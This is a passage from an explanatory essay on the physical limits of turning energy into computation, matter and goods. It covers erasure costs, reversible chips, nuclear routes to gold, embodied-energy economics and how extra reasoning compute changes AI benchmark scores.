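In the limit of very fast erasure, with an error rate of 0.5%, the cell still produced about 4k of extra entropy, bringing the total heat to about 4.7 kT, or roughly seven times the Landauer bound. Each tenfold increase in speed needed only about 0.07 volts more at the peak. The simulation leaves out manufacturing defects and assumes finer control of the voltages than real chips allow. In the simulation, running the cell at a lower voltage can cut the heat by orders of magnitude, but it exponentially shortens the time the cell reliably stores its bit.

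Quantum effects may offer other ways to save time. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes an experiment that used quantum tunnelling to erase bits at the Landauer bound several orders of magnitude faster than earlier experiments. In the models of *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024), a larger quantum system can get close to the bound in a fixed time, so the agent can make up for a shortage of time with more equipment, as with the ten slow processors.

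### How far today's chips are from the bound

Practical computers give off many orders of magnitude more heat than the Landauer bound requires. A logic gate in a modern chip might plausibly have wiring with a capacitance of one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads) and switch at 0.7 volts. Each switch then wastes ½CV², about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 85,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature. A useful operation such as a multiplication takes many switches. Much of the excess energy goes toward reliability, since an ordinary chip uses many electrons to hold each bit and can tolerate some of them straying.

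Even Drexler's mechanical computer would use 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. That is about 21,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, though a single operation may handle many bits.

For sixty years the number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years, a trend called Koomey's law. A factor of 85,000 is a little over sixteen doublings, so at that pace the gate in the example would reach the bound in about 26 years. The trend may not last that long. Basile and Proesmans conclude only that they know of no fundamental physical reason why it could not continue for several more decades.

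Reversible chips could in principle go below the bound, but they have only just begun to recover energy. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually. The chip drew around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

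Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports *recovery factors* of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles a second. The recovery factor is the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat. In Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, the share of energy recovered is 1 minus the inverse of this factor, which comes to 29% for the adder and 44% for the capacitors. A factor of 1.41 would bring the gate in the example down from 85,000 times the Landauer bound to about 60,000 times.

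Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company's engineers had put most of their effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple. FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. A 4,000-fold improvement would leave the example gate at about twenty times the bound. FirstPrinciples also reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says its chips need somewhat more silicon and have a lower top speed, so they use more matter and time to save energy, as the theory predicts.

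### Energy held and energy spent

The Landauer bound doesn't limit how many steps a computer can perform in a second. Another bound does, and it depends on how much energy the machine contains. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, needs at least a time

t = h / 4E

to change into a state that a measurement can tell apart from the old one with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant.

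The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies Eₙ, present with probabilities pₙ, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The old and new states are fully distinguishable only when the oscillations cancel, so that the averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ), weighted by pₙ, are both zero. For any x from zero upwards,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

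Putting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the parts leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which rearranges to the bound.

One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ steps a second. This is the limit for flipping back and forth between two states; for a long sequence of new states, it is half that. The machine has to contain the joule but doesn't use it up, so it can go on using the same joule indefinitely. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each then runs more slowly and the total number of steps stays the same.

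Lloyd applied the bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (mc²) and could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit about a thousand times lower for a highly parallel machine, and at 10⁴² operations a second for one that does everything in sequence.

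In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of this energy is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. To release it, Lloyd's machine would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvins, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine could get rid of errors only by radiating them from its surface, so it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, the one-litre computer would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to correct its errors, slightly more than the entire output of the Sun.

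### Room for bits

Memory has a limit of its own. To store a number of bits, a system needs enough distinct states to represent them, and its maximum entropy S counts those states. The most it can store is S/(k ln 2) bits. For Lloyd's litre of hot radiation this is about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and it varies with energy and volume as

bits ∝ E^(3/4) V^(1/4)

Doubling the energy in the same volume raises the memory by 68%, doubling the volume with the same energy raises it by 19%, and doubling both doubles it. The maximum speed depends only on the energy. Lloyd calculates that compressing the kilogram into a black hole would leave the speed limit at 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second but reduce the memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

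Cold, solid matter is a more plausible material. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and Lloyd sees no physical reason why each could not store a bit. If the natural forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic operations, such a computer might reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A stored bit also needs a barrier between its two states, built from matter and high enough to keep heat from flipping the bit. The chance of a flip falls off as e^(−B/kT), where B is the height of the barrier, so a moderately high barrier can preserve a bit for a very long time without any power.

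| What the agent needs | What limits it | Best rate that physics allows |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | Energy the machine contains | 6 × 10³³ a second for each joule held |
| Erased bits | Negentropy it uses up | One bit for one bit, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ for each joule of work at 300 K |
| Stored bits | Matter and volume | About 10²⁵ for each kilogram of ordinary matter, at one bit per nucleus |

How far a stock of energy and matter goes depends on what kind of computation a goal requires. Bostrom's agent that calculates the decimals of pi, for example, might want to keep every digit. The Sun's whole output could supply the energy for 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ blank bits a second. At one bit per nucleus, those bits would fill 1.3 × 10²² kilograms of matter every second, using up a mass equal to the Earth's in less than eight minutes. The agent would run out of matter to store digits in long before it ran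 out of sunlight. If it instead undid each calculation after working out the digit, it could use far less energy and matter.

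## Can any kind of object be made from generic matter and energy?

Any matter with enough distinct states can store the digits of pi, but a loaf of bread requires particular kinds of atoms in a particular arrangement. An agent that has only hydrogen and free energy needs a way to turn them into bread, violins or whatever else its goal requires. If a duplicate is as good as an original, the difficulty depends on whether the agent has to rearrange atoms, position them individually, or change one element into another.

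### Rearranging atoms

Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but don't turn one element into another. *Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) uses the example of ammonia. Three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen make two molecules of ammonia, and no catalyst or factory could make three ammonia molecules from them, because there are too few atoms.

When the right atoms are present, the change in free energy sets the minimum work needed to rearrange them. Turning graphite into diamond at room temperature and pressure takes at least about 240 kilojoules per kilogram, so the electric-bicycle battery described earlier stores enough energy to make seven kilograms. Manufacturers use far more in practice. One common method squeezes the carbon at over 50,000 atmospheres and heats it to around 1,400°C.

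For an agent limited to chemistry, "matter" is about ninety separate resources, one for each naturally occurring element, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, the acetone and air that feed Drexler's proposed manufacturing machine supply mainly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, so the machine could make the diamond for a ring but not the gold band.

### Building to atomic precision

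Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide. This makes vast numbers of small molecules, but it is a poor way to control the position of every atom in a large object. *Atomically precise manufacturing* would use machines to bring reactive molecules together at chosen places. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins, joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA.

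Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley disagreed publicly about how far machines could go beyond this. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate tiny arm to control each of the dozen or so atoms around a reaction. He said these arms would be too fat to fit, because they would themselves be made of atoms, and too sticky, because an atom might bond to an arm and stay there.

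Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a stiff arm presses one reactive molecule against the object being built, and ordinary chemical forces complete the bond. He cited enzymes and ribosomes as evidence that molecular machines can build molecules. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so they cannot make many materials engineers want, such as steel and crystalline silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

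Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build some things, but not that such machines could build every stable arrangement of atoms. The argument that free energy, matter and computation can serve almost any goal depends on something close to the second claim. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the speed or the error rate that such machines would achieve. Deutsch lists "molecular assemblers" among several technologies whose possibility people have disputed more from intuition than from science.

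Experimenters can position single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used the extremely sharp needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Physicists have since used similar needles to make transistors and quantum processors, placing phosphorus atoms in silicon to within about one atomic spacing. Other researchers design new proteins and have cells make them. But as of 2026 nobody has built a general-purpose machine like the one Drexler proposed.

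Scale is a large part of the problem. A kilogram contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, so a needle that placed one every second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to place them all, more than twenty million times the age of the universe. To make a kilogram in an hour, Drexler's machine would have to place about 3 × 10²¹ atoms a second, using an immense number of arms in parallel.

### Changing one element into another

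The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Iron has 26, gold 79, mercury 80 and lead 82. Changing that number takes a nuclear reaction, and the energy involved depends on the nucleus's *binding energy*, which is the energy needed to pull it apart into separate protons and neutrons. A nucleus has slightly less mass than its parts, and the difference gives the binding energy:

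B = (Zm_p + Nm_n − M)c²

where Z is the number of protons, N the number of neutrons, m_p and m_n their masses, and M the mass of the nucleus. Per particle, B is zero for ordinary hydrogen, 7.1 million electronvolts for helium, 8.8 million for iron and 7.9 million for gold. Chemical bonds involve only a few electronvolts.

Binding energy per particle peaks around iron and nickel because two forces oppose each other. The strong nuclear force holds each particle to its near neighbours, while protons repel one another electrically across the whole nucleus. Most of the particles in a small nucleus are at its surface and have few neighbours, so adding more particles binds them all more tightly. In a large nucleus, the extra repulsion outweighs this gain.

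Fusing light nuclei into nuclei no heavier than iron therefore releases energy, as does splitting heavy nuclei into ones closer to iron. Making gold from iron takes at least 9 × 10¹⁰ joules per gram, or about 25,000 kilowatt-hours, based on the masses of the two nuclei. Making gold from hydrogen would release about 7 × 10¹¹ joules per gram overall, because the particles in gold are much more tightly bound than those in hydrogen.

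An agent with only hydrogen would not need any net energy to make gold, but it would need a practical method. Nuclei repel each other, so a machine has to drive them together at great speed, and most collisions produce something other than gold. According to the Wigner Research Centre for Physics in Hungary, physicists can in theory turn nearly any nucleus into a different element, but the energy required makes this far too expensive on an industrial scale.

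### What a gram of gold costs

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, turns lead into gold as a side effect. The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV*, measured how often this happens, and a physics journal published the result in 2025. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* describes the process:

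1. Two beams of lead nuclei travel in opposite directions at 99.999993% of the speed of light.
2. Some nuclei narrowly miss each other. At this speed, a nucleus's electric field flattens into a thin pancake, which reaches the other nucleus as a brief pulse of light.
3. The pulse can knock protons and neutrons out of the nucleus. If exactly three protons leave, 79 remain, and the lead has become gold.

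Instruments about 112 metres from the collision point detected the ejected protons and neutrons, and the physicists inferred the element from the number of protons rather than detecting the gold itself. The signals for three protons were weak and overlapped with others, and the estimated rate of gold production is uncertain by about a third.

From 2015 to 2018 the LHC's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together weighed 29 trillionths of a gram. In *Alchemy by pure light*, the accelerator physicist Jowett (2025) explains that nobody could have kept even that. Most of the nuclei were unstable forms that last about a minute, and they hit the beam pipe and broke up within tens of milliseconds. The purified lead CERN starts with also costs more by weight than gold.

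CERN used 1,290 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 55% of it for the LHC, according to CERN's *Energy*. Dividing just one such year of the LHC's electricity by the mass of all the gold it made from 2015 to 2018 gives about 9 × 10²⁵ joules per gram, which is the Sun's entire output for about a quarter of a second. CERN built the LHC to study particles and made the gold by accident, so this figure is not the least energy that making gold would take.

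A much cheaper route starts with mercury. *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025) proposes surrounding a fusion reactor with mercury-198, a form that makes up a tenth of natural mercury. A fast neutron knocks another neutron out of the mercury nucleus, leaving mercury-197, which decays into stable gold with a half-life of 64 hours. The incoming neutron needs about 9 million electronvolts of energy. Neutrons from the fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, have 14 million, while most neutrons from today's fission reactors have far too little.

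Researchers at Marathon Fusion, a company with a commercial interest in the idea, simulated a plant that makes about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat. That comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁰ joules of heat per gram, and the plant could still use the heat to generate electricity. Nobody has built such a plant. The gold would contain a small amount of a radioactive isotope and might need to be stored for 7 to 18 years, depending on how strict the safety standard is.

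The yield also depends heavily on the reactor. Parisi and Azad (2026) calculate in *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* that only mercury-198, about a tenth of natural mercury, is worth using in the neutron stream expected from a magnetic fusion reactor. If better technology made the stream a hundred times as dense, neutrons could also strip down heavier forms of mercury in steps of about two years each. About 93% of natural mercury would then become gold within thirty years.

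| Route to gold | Energy per gram |
|---|---|
| From hydrogen, with a perfect machine | Releases 7 × 10¹¹ J |
| From iron, with a perfect machine | Uses at least 9 × 10¹⁰ J |
| From mercury-198, in the simulated fusion plant | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ J of heat, which remains usable |
| From lead, as a by-product of the LHC | About 9 × 10²⁵ J |

### What conservation laws rule out

An agent with plenty of energy but no matter could turn energy into particles through violent enough collisions, but each proton made this way comes with an antiproton or another particle of antimatter to balance it. *Baryon number* counts protons, neutrons and their relatives, minus the corresponding antiparticles, and no experiment has ever detected a change in this total.

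Making a kilogram of ordinary matter from pure energy therefore takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, twice what E = mc² gives for the kilogram alone. The other half becomes a kilogram of antimatter. The agent has to keep it away from the product, because on contact both would turn back into radiation. Deutsch includes this in his sketch of a machine that makes gold from a small amount of hydrogen and a large amount of energy: it creates particles and antiparticles in pairs, discards the antiparticles and builds gold from the rest. (Even this would use about 500 billion times less energy per gram than the LHC.)

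Under conservation laws of this kind, an agent can make the object it wants, but it has to make something else too. Deutsch points out that two tasks that are each impossible alone can be possible together if they would break a conservation law by equal and opposite amounts. For example, an accelerator can turn energy into a proton and an antiproton together, though no machine can turn energy into just one of them.

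Baryon number may not be conserved under all conditions. The universe contains far more matter than antimatter, and many physicists suspect that a process soon after the Big Bang created the imbalance. But physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, so an agent could hardly count on finding an exception.

Other objects can't be made, however much matter and energy is available. Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Nobody can make a ring of pure gold-195 that lasts a century either, because that isotope has a half-life of 186 days.

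### The universal constructor

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could build a copy of itself by using a description of itself twice. The machine first follows the description as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both of these ways.

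The same machine could build other things if it had different instructions, and von Neumann called a machine that could build anything in its world a *universal constructor*. According to *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026), he first tried to design a self-copying machine from atoms and failed. He succeeded only in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change by simple rules. His constructor could fill squares of the grid without having to find raw materials or fuel, so his success didn't settle whether a real one is possible.

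*Constructor theory*, which Deutsch proposed and developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto, has as its basic principle that all other laws of physics can be expressed as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why (*Constructor Theory of Information*, 2014). A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation repeatedly, such as a catalyst, a ribosome or a car factory. A transformation is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a constructor could cause it.

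The theory deals only with kinds of object. In Deutsch's example, turning a structure with the Eiffel Tower's specification into a billion toy models is a task in his sense, but turning that particular tower into them is not.

Deutsch argues that, with the right knowledge, people can achieve any task that the laws of nature allow, as accurately as they like. If the obstacle to a task is a lack of knowledge or wealth, it is local and someone could overcome it. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew, that fact is itself a law of nature, so the task was never possible.

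The argument is neat, but it relies heavily on its definitions. Any permanent obstacle counts as a law, so every task that no law forbids is achievable. This doesn't settle which tasks those are. Smalley, for instance, could accept the whole argument and still maintain that some law of chemistry forbids Drexler's machines.

Being able to make something also does not guarantee being able to turn it back, which a currency requires. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (Violaris, 2024) shows that a task can be possible and its reverse impossible even when the underlying laws of motion work equally well in both directions.

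Deutsch conjectures that a universal constructor could exist. His plausibility argument is that engineers could turn the instructions for anything humans can build into a program for a robot with human-like hands. If some possible task needed knowledge that only aliens could create, the aliens could program their own robot, and the two robots together could do everything that either species could. In 2026, Marletto and colleagues still described the universal constructor as an assumption, though they expected someone to find a proof. Their constructor would obtain its own power and raw materials and repair itself, so its user would have to supply only a program.

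### Knowledge as a separate input

With such a machine, matter and energy would be easier to obtain than the knowledge needed to program it. Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations someone can bring about without creating new knowledge, and he expects wealth to consist almost entirely of knowledge once universal constructors exist. Bostrom's "mature technology" seems to require both the machine and a complete library of programs for it. Omohundro's list of four resources does not include such a library.

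Energy and computation can help an agent find a program, but nobody knows how much of them a given program will take to find. Suppose the program is 200 bits long, enough to specify a very short protein of 46 amino acids. An agent that already has the program can overwrite old memory with a copy using as little as 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature. An agent that doesn't know which program works might have to try all 2²⁰⁰ of them. If each attempt erased a single bit at that minimum energy per bit, the search would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in nearly 400,000 years.

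Reversible computation could avoid most of that erasure, but the agent would still have to search. Researchers do far better than blind search because they have theories and partial successes to guide them. How much better varies by problem, and they can rarely predict it. Physicists can calculate the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but they have no such formula for making a discovery. An agent could use a great deal of energy looking for a recipe and still not find it.

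Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to perfect a wide range of technologies, including molecular manufacturing, but he allows that it might leave some undeveloped because they would take more resources than their benefits justified.

### Mature technology as an assumption

The claim that an agent with mature technology could make any kind of object physics permits is close to true by the definition of mature technology. If Deutsch is right, people lack only the knowledge and resources to develop such technology, which is a reason to take the claim seriously. But we can't infer from this when the technology will be developed, or how likely a particular agent is to attain it.

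The starting materials matter as well. Deutsch calls a version of a task *pharaonic* if it includes all the preliminaries, such as finding the raw materials and building the machines. The name refers to the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. Whether an agent can complete the pharaonic version depends partly on what is available nearby. Some objects also take a long history to produce, however good the technology is.

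The history of making gold gives some support to both optimists and doubters. Alchemists failed for centuries because no chemical process can turn other metals into gold, but nuclear physics later made it possible. The simulated fusion plant would use over a thousand trillion times less energy per gram of gold than the LHC, so a terrible conversion rate today is weak evidence about what better machines could achieve. But physicists at Harvard first made gold by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons in 1940, as Jowett recounts. More than eighty years later, the factory that would use the same reaction exists only in simulations, so mercury stockpiled in the meantime could not have been turned into gold on an industrial scale.

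## How freely do energy and computation convert into other goods today?

Existing industries turn energy and raw materials into an enormous range of goods, though no factory yet turns mercury into gold. If energy is close to an all-purpose resource, things that take more energy to make might cost more.

### Energy as a measure of value

Frederick Soddy, who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that real wealth comes from a flow of energy, mostly sunlight, and that money was no longer tied to that flow. Unlike a heap of coal, a debt can grow at compound interest forever. In the early 1930s an American movement called Technocracy wanted engineers to run industry and to replace money with energy certificates. Its leader, Howard Scott, lost credibility when people learned that he had misrepresented his background.

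The ecologist Howard Odum later added up all the sunlight that goes, directly or indirectly, into making something, and called the total *emergy*. Odum and Arding, in *Emergy Analysis of Shrimp Mariculture in Ecuador*, argue that market prices are a poor measure of wealth, because a tank of petrol drives a car just as far whatever it costs. The idea of measuring value by energy had come back repeatedly by 1982, when the subtitle of Berndt's *From technocracy to net energy analysis* mentioned "recurring energy theories of value".

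### Costanza's test

Robert Costanza, a student of Odum's, tested whether prices follow energy. He recalls in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future* that *Science* rejected his paper without review, then published it in 1980 after the economist Herman Daly wrote to the editors. Robert Herendeen, who had helped develop the method, disputed the result. The two then tested it together in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984).

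A product's *embodied energy* is the total energy used to make it, including the fuel burned by the manufacturer's suppliers. Suppose a steelworks burns 880 megajoules of fuel and buys $20 of machinery to make $100 of steel, while a machine maker burns 100 megajoules and buys $50 of steel to make $100 of machinery. The embodied energy of each product depends on that of the other, so one has to solve for both at once. A dollar of steel embodies 10 megajoules and a dollar of machinery 6. Per dollar of product, the steelworks burns almost nine times as much fuel as the machine maker, but steel embodies less than twice as much energy as machinery.

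Costanza and Herendeen did the same for the whole US economy, with one equation for each industry j:

Eⱼ + Σ εᵢUᵢⱼ = Σ εᵢVⱼᵢ

Here Eⱼ is the energy the industry takes in directly, Uᵢⱼ is the dollar value of product i that it buys, and Vⱼᵢ is the dollar value of product i that it makes. The unknown εᵢ is the energy embodied in a dollar of product i. If prices were exactly proportional to embodied energy, ε would be the same for every product.

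Economists usually treat households and government as final customers. Costanza made them industries. Households buy food, petrol and housing and sell labour, while government provides services in return for taxes. The energy behind a haircut therefore includes a share of the barber's dinners and heating. (His 1980 study also counted sunlight, which the joint paper leaves out.)

The joint paper covers 87 industries in 1963, 1967 and 1972. Its main measure is R², the share of the variation in industries' dollar output that a straight-line relationship with embodied energy accounts for. When Costanza and Herendeen counted fuel where industries burned it, R² was about 0.98 in all three years. Households and government are so large that they dominate this figure. Leaving them out of the comparison, while still counting the energy behind their services, lowered R² to between 0.85 and 0.87.

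The result also depends on where energy enters the accounts. If it all enters through the five energy industries, such as coal mining and electricity, a coal mine appears to consume all the energy in the coal it sells. R² for the 85 industries then falls to about 0.25, but leaving out the energy industries brings it back up to about 0.88.

Lavine and Butler's *Use of Embodied Energy Values to Price Environmental Factors* (1982) found that a measure based on sunlight might explain 92 to 99% of the variation across 87 industries.

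### Is the result built into the method?

Critics, including Herendeen himself in 1981, suspected that counting labour guaranteed the result. Wages typically make up 30 to 50% of an industry's costs, so counting labour adds a large common component to every industry's energy figure, which should make the figures more alike.

To check, Costanza and Herendeen recalculated the 1967 figures with invented patterns of labour use. In the "mirror image" pattern, they assigned correspondingly below-average labour use to industries that had used more than average, and vice versa.

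| Labour counted in each industry | R² | Spread of energy per dollar (standard deviation ÷ mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 1.02 |
| Actual amount | 0.866 | 0.64 |
| Fixed share of value added | 0.832 | 0.65 |
| Fixed share of all inputs | 0.457 | 0.97 |
| Mirror image of the actual amount | 0.013 | 1.22 |

The mirror image nearly eliminated the correlation, but it would have produced it too if adding labour did so automatically. This is good evidence against the objection, though the two authors looked for a general proof and didn't find one.

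An earlier theorem of Herendeen's helps explain the result. Every product embodies the same energy per dollar if each industry's direct energy use is proportional to its net input in dollars, which in this model is its income from property, such as profits and rent. In the American data, industries that burned more fuel tended to earn more of this income. This pattern was found in one economy at one time, and no law of thermodynamics requires it.

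R² also makes the fit look closer than it is for any single product. Large industries tend to have both large sales and large energy use, so the totals rise together even when energy per dollar varies. In 1967 a dollar's worth of paving material embodied about 560 megajoules, about 17 times the 33 megajoules embodied in a dollar of real estate. Costanza and Herendeen limit their claim to large groups of goods and compare it to the gas laws, which describe large numbers of molecules together but not each one.

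### A cost is not a conversion

Even a perfect correlation would not show that energy can be converted into everything on sale. Embodied energy measures the energy producers used, and they used it alongside skills, machines and materials. The energy used to provide a haircut, for example, could not produce one without a barber. The energy isn't stored in the product either. Making a tonne of cement takes billions of joules, essentially none of which can be recovered from the cement. By the formal test for a currency, embodied energy resembles an input with hardly any yield.

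Someone with spare electricity today can get a haircut only by selling the electricity and paying a barber. This conversion depends on money and other people's willingness to trade, and its rate can change. A household can sell the output of its solar panels without affecting the market, but an agent trying to sell half a country's electricity would drive down the price.

Costanza now thinks "energy cost" is a more accurate term than "energy value". Costs and prices tend to converge in a well-functioning market, which would explain the correlation he found. Daly, in *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies*, insists that the second law of thermodynamics does not imply an energy theory of value. A report from the Solar Energy Research Institute in the United States argues that energy theories of value fail for the same reasons as the labour theory of value,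 because a single factor can't account for things like existing equipment or people's differing tastes.

### Matter that gets away

Costanza treats energy as the basic input partly because sunlight reaches the Earth continually, while almost no matter does. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen concluded from the same fact that "matter matters, too." People can melt down a scrapped car, but they can't gather up the rubber that wore off its tyres. The machines that recover materials also wear out and shed material. He concluded that complete recycling is impossible however much energy is available, and proposed this as a fourth law of thermodynamics.

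The physicists' answer is that dispersal increases entropy, and free energy can pay to reverse it. For a substance that makes up a small fraction x of the molecules in a mixture, the least work needed to extract a mole of it is approximately

W = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. Seawater contains roughly one gram of gold in every 100 million tonnes. The formula gives about 430 joules to extract that gram, less than 1% of the energy in a charged phone.

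The difficulty is handling the water. Just lifting 100 million tonnes of it by one metre takes about two billion times as much work as the minimum needed to extract the gold. If the gold were ten times as dilute, that minimum would rise by only 28 joules, but there would be ten times as much water to process. In the 1920s the chemist Fritz Haber hoped to pay Germany's war reparations with gold from the sea, but he gave up after measuring how little was there.

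Energy can already recover less dilute substances, such as carbon dioxide, which makes up about 0.04% of the air. Extracting a gram of it takes at least about 430 joules. Existing machines use roughly fifteen to twenty-five times that, and plants have extracted it with sunlight for hundreds of millions of years. Georgescu-Roegen was therefore wrong to call the limit on recovering scattered matter a law of physics, but he was right about much of what an economy loses, because recovering thinly scattered matter currently costs more than it is worth.

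### From electricity to computation

Artificial intelligence is the clearest current example of converting energy into something more versatile. A data centre turns electricity into computation, and people can use the same chips to write software or check a proof.

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to all of New York state, according to *AI data centers*, a July 2026 overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put total AI computing capacity at over 15 million times that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the power required at over 10 gigawatts.

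Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI separately estimates that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing on an AI chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running it flat out for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $490 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip sold for around $25,000 or more. Five years of power would cost about a tenth as much as the chip, even though the chip uses many thousands of times more energy than the Landauer bound. An agent with a power station but no chips can do almost no computation, and it can't make chips from electricity and sand without a fabrication plant, which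 very few companies know how to build.

Spending more money doesn't quickly increase the supply of advanced chips or of power for data centres. A leading chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A new data centre may also wait years for a grid connection. Some developers have installed gas turbines on site, but turbines also have waiting lists, and running them usually requires a permit.

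By June 2026, five of the biggest builders of data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course to spend more cash on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI. This spending can win chips from rival buyers immediately, but it adds to the world's supply only when new plants open. Such bottlenecks may not explain the slower growth since 2023, because that year's surge followed the release of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100. Still, the slowdown shows how much the rate of conversion depends on the state of one industry.

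### From computation to results

Computation has become useful for a wide variety of goals. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples ranging from a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The paper's own experiments measure how much extra computation helps with much simpler tasks.

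The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They cover 136 tasks, with four versions of each. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 AI models every question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each. This is a strict standard, since one mistake in sixteen answers counts as failure.

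Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Each step takes more computation, and users can set how much of this reasoning a model does. On the high setting, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 6,616 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per question, compared with 29 on the low setting.

| Type of task | Low setting | High setting | Gain in percentage points |
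|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% | 20.6 |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% | 5.2 |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 |

About 230 times as much reasoning almost eliminated the failures in mathematics but made little difference to vision. The pattern was similar across all 18 models, where the high reasoning setting added an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction but only 1.9 on counting objects. A model that reasons for longer can catch a slip in a calculation, but if it has miscounted the mugs in a picture, it may just keep reasoning from the wrong number.

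Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, so the scores don't show how well models perform in everyday use. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), another group's set of 2,876 questions about images, also reports consistent failures on visual tasks that are easy for people.

The conversion rates depend on the model as well as the task. Gemini 4 Neon, from the same family as Carbon, gained nothing overall from over twelve times as much reasoning. People were most accurate on the candidate questions about vision and least accurate on those about mathematics, the reverse of the models' order.

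Computation can also improve vision when it is used to train a better model. On their highest settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on vision, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2% with about half as many reasoning tokens. But training also takes data and new ideas, so computation alone can't account for the improvement. An agent that had only the older model could not have achieved the same improvement by letting it think for longer.

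## Does free energy buy more if it is spent later?

The minimum work needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Because the universe is cooling, a joule could erase vastly more bits in the distant future than it can today. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should gather its energy early and leave it unused for up to a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues reply that erasing a bit uses up negentropy rather than energy, and that negentropy doesn't become more valuable over time.

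### The case for waiting

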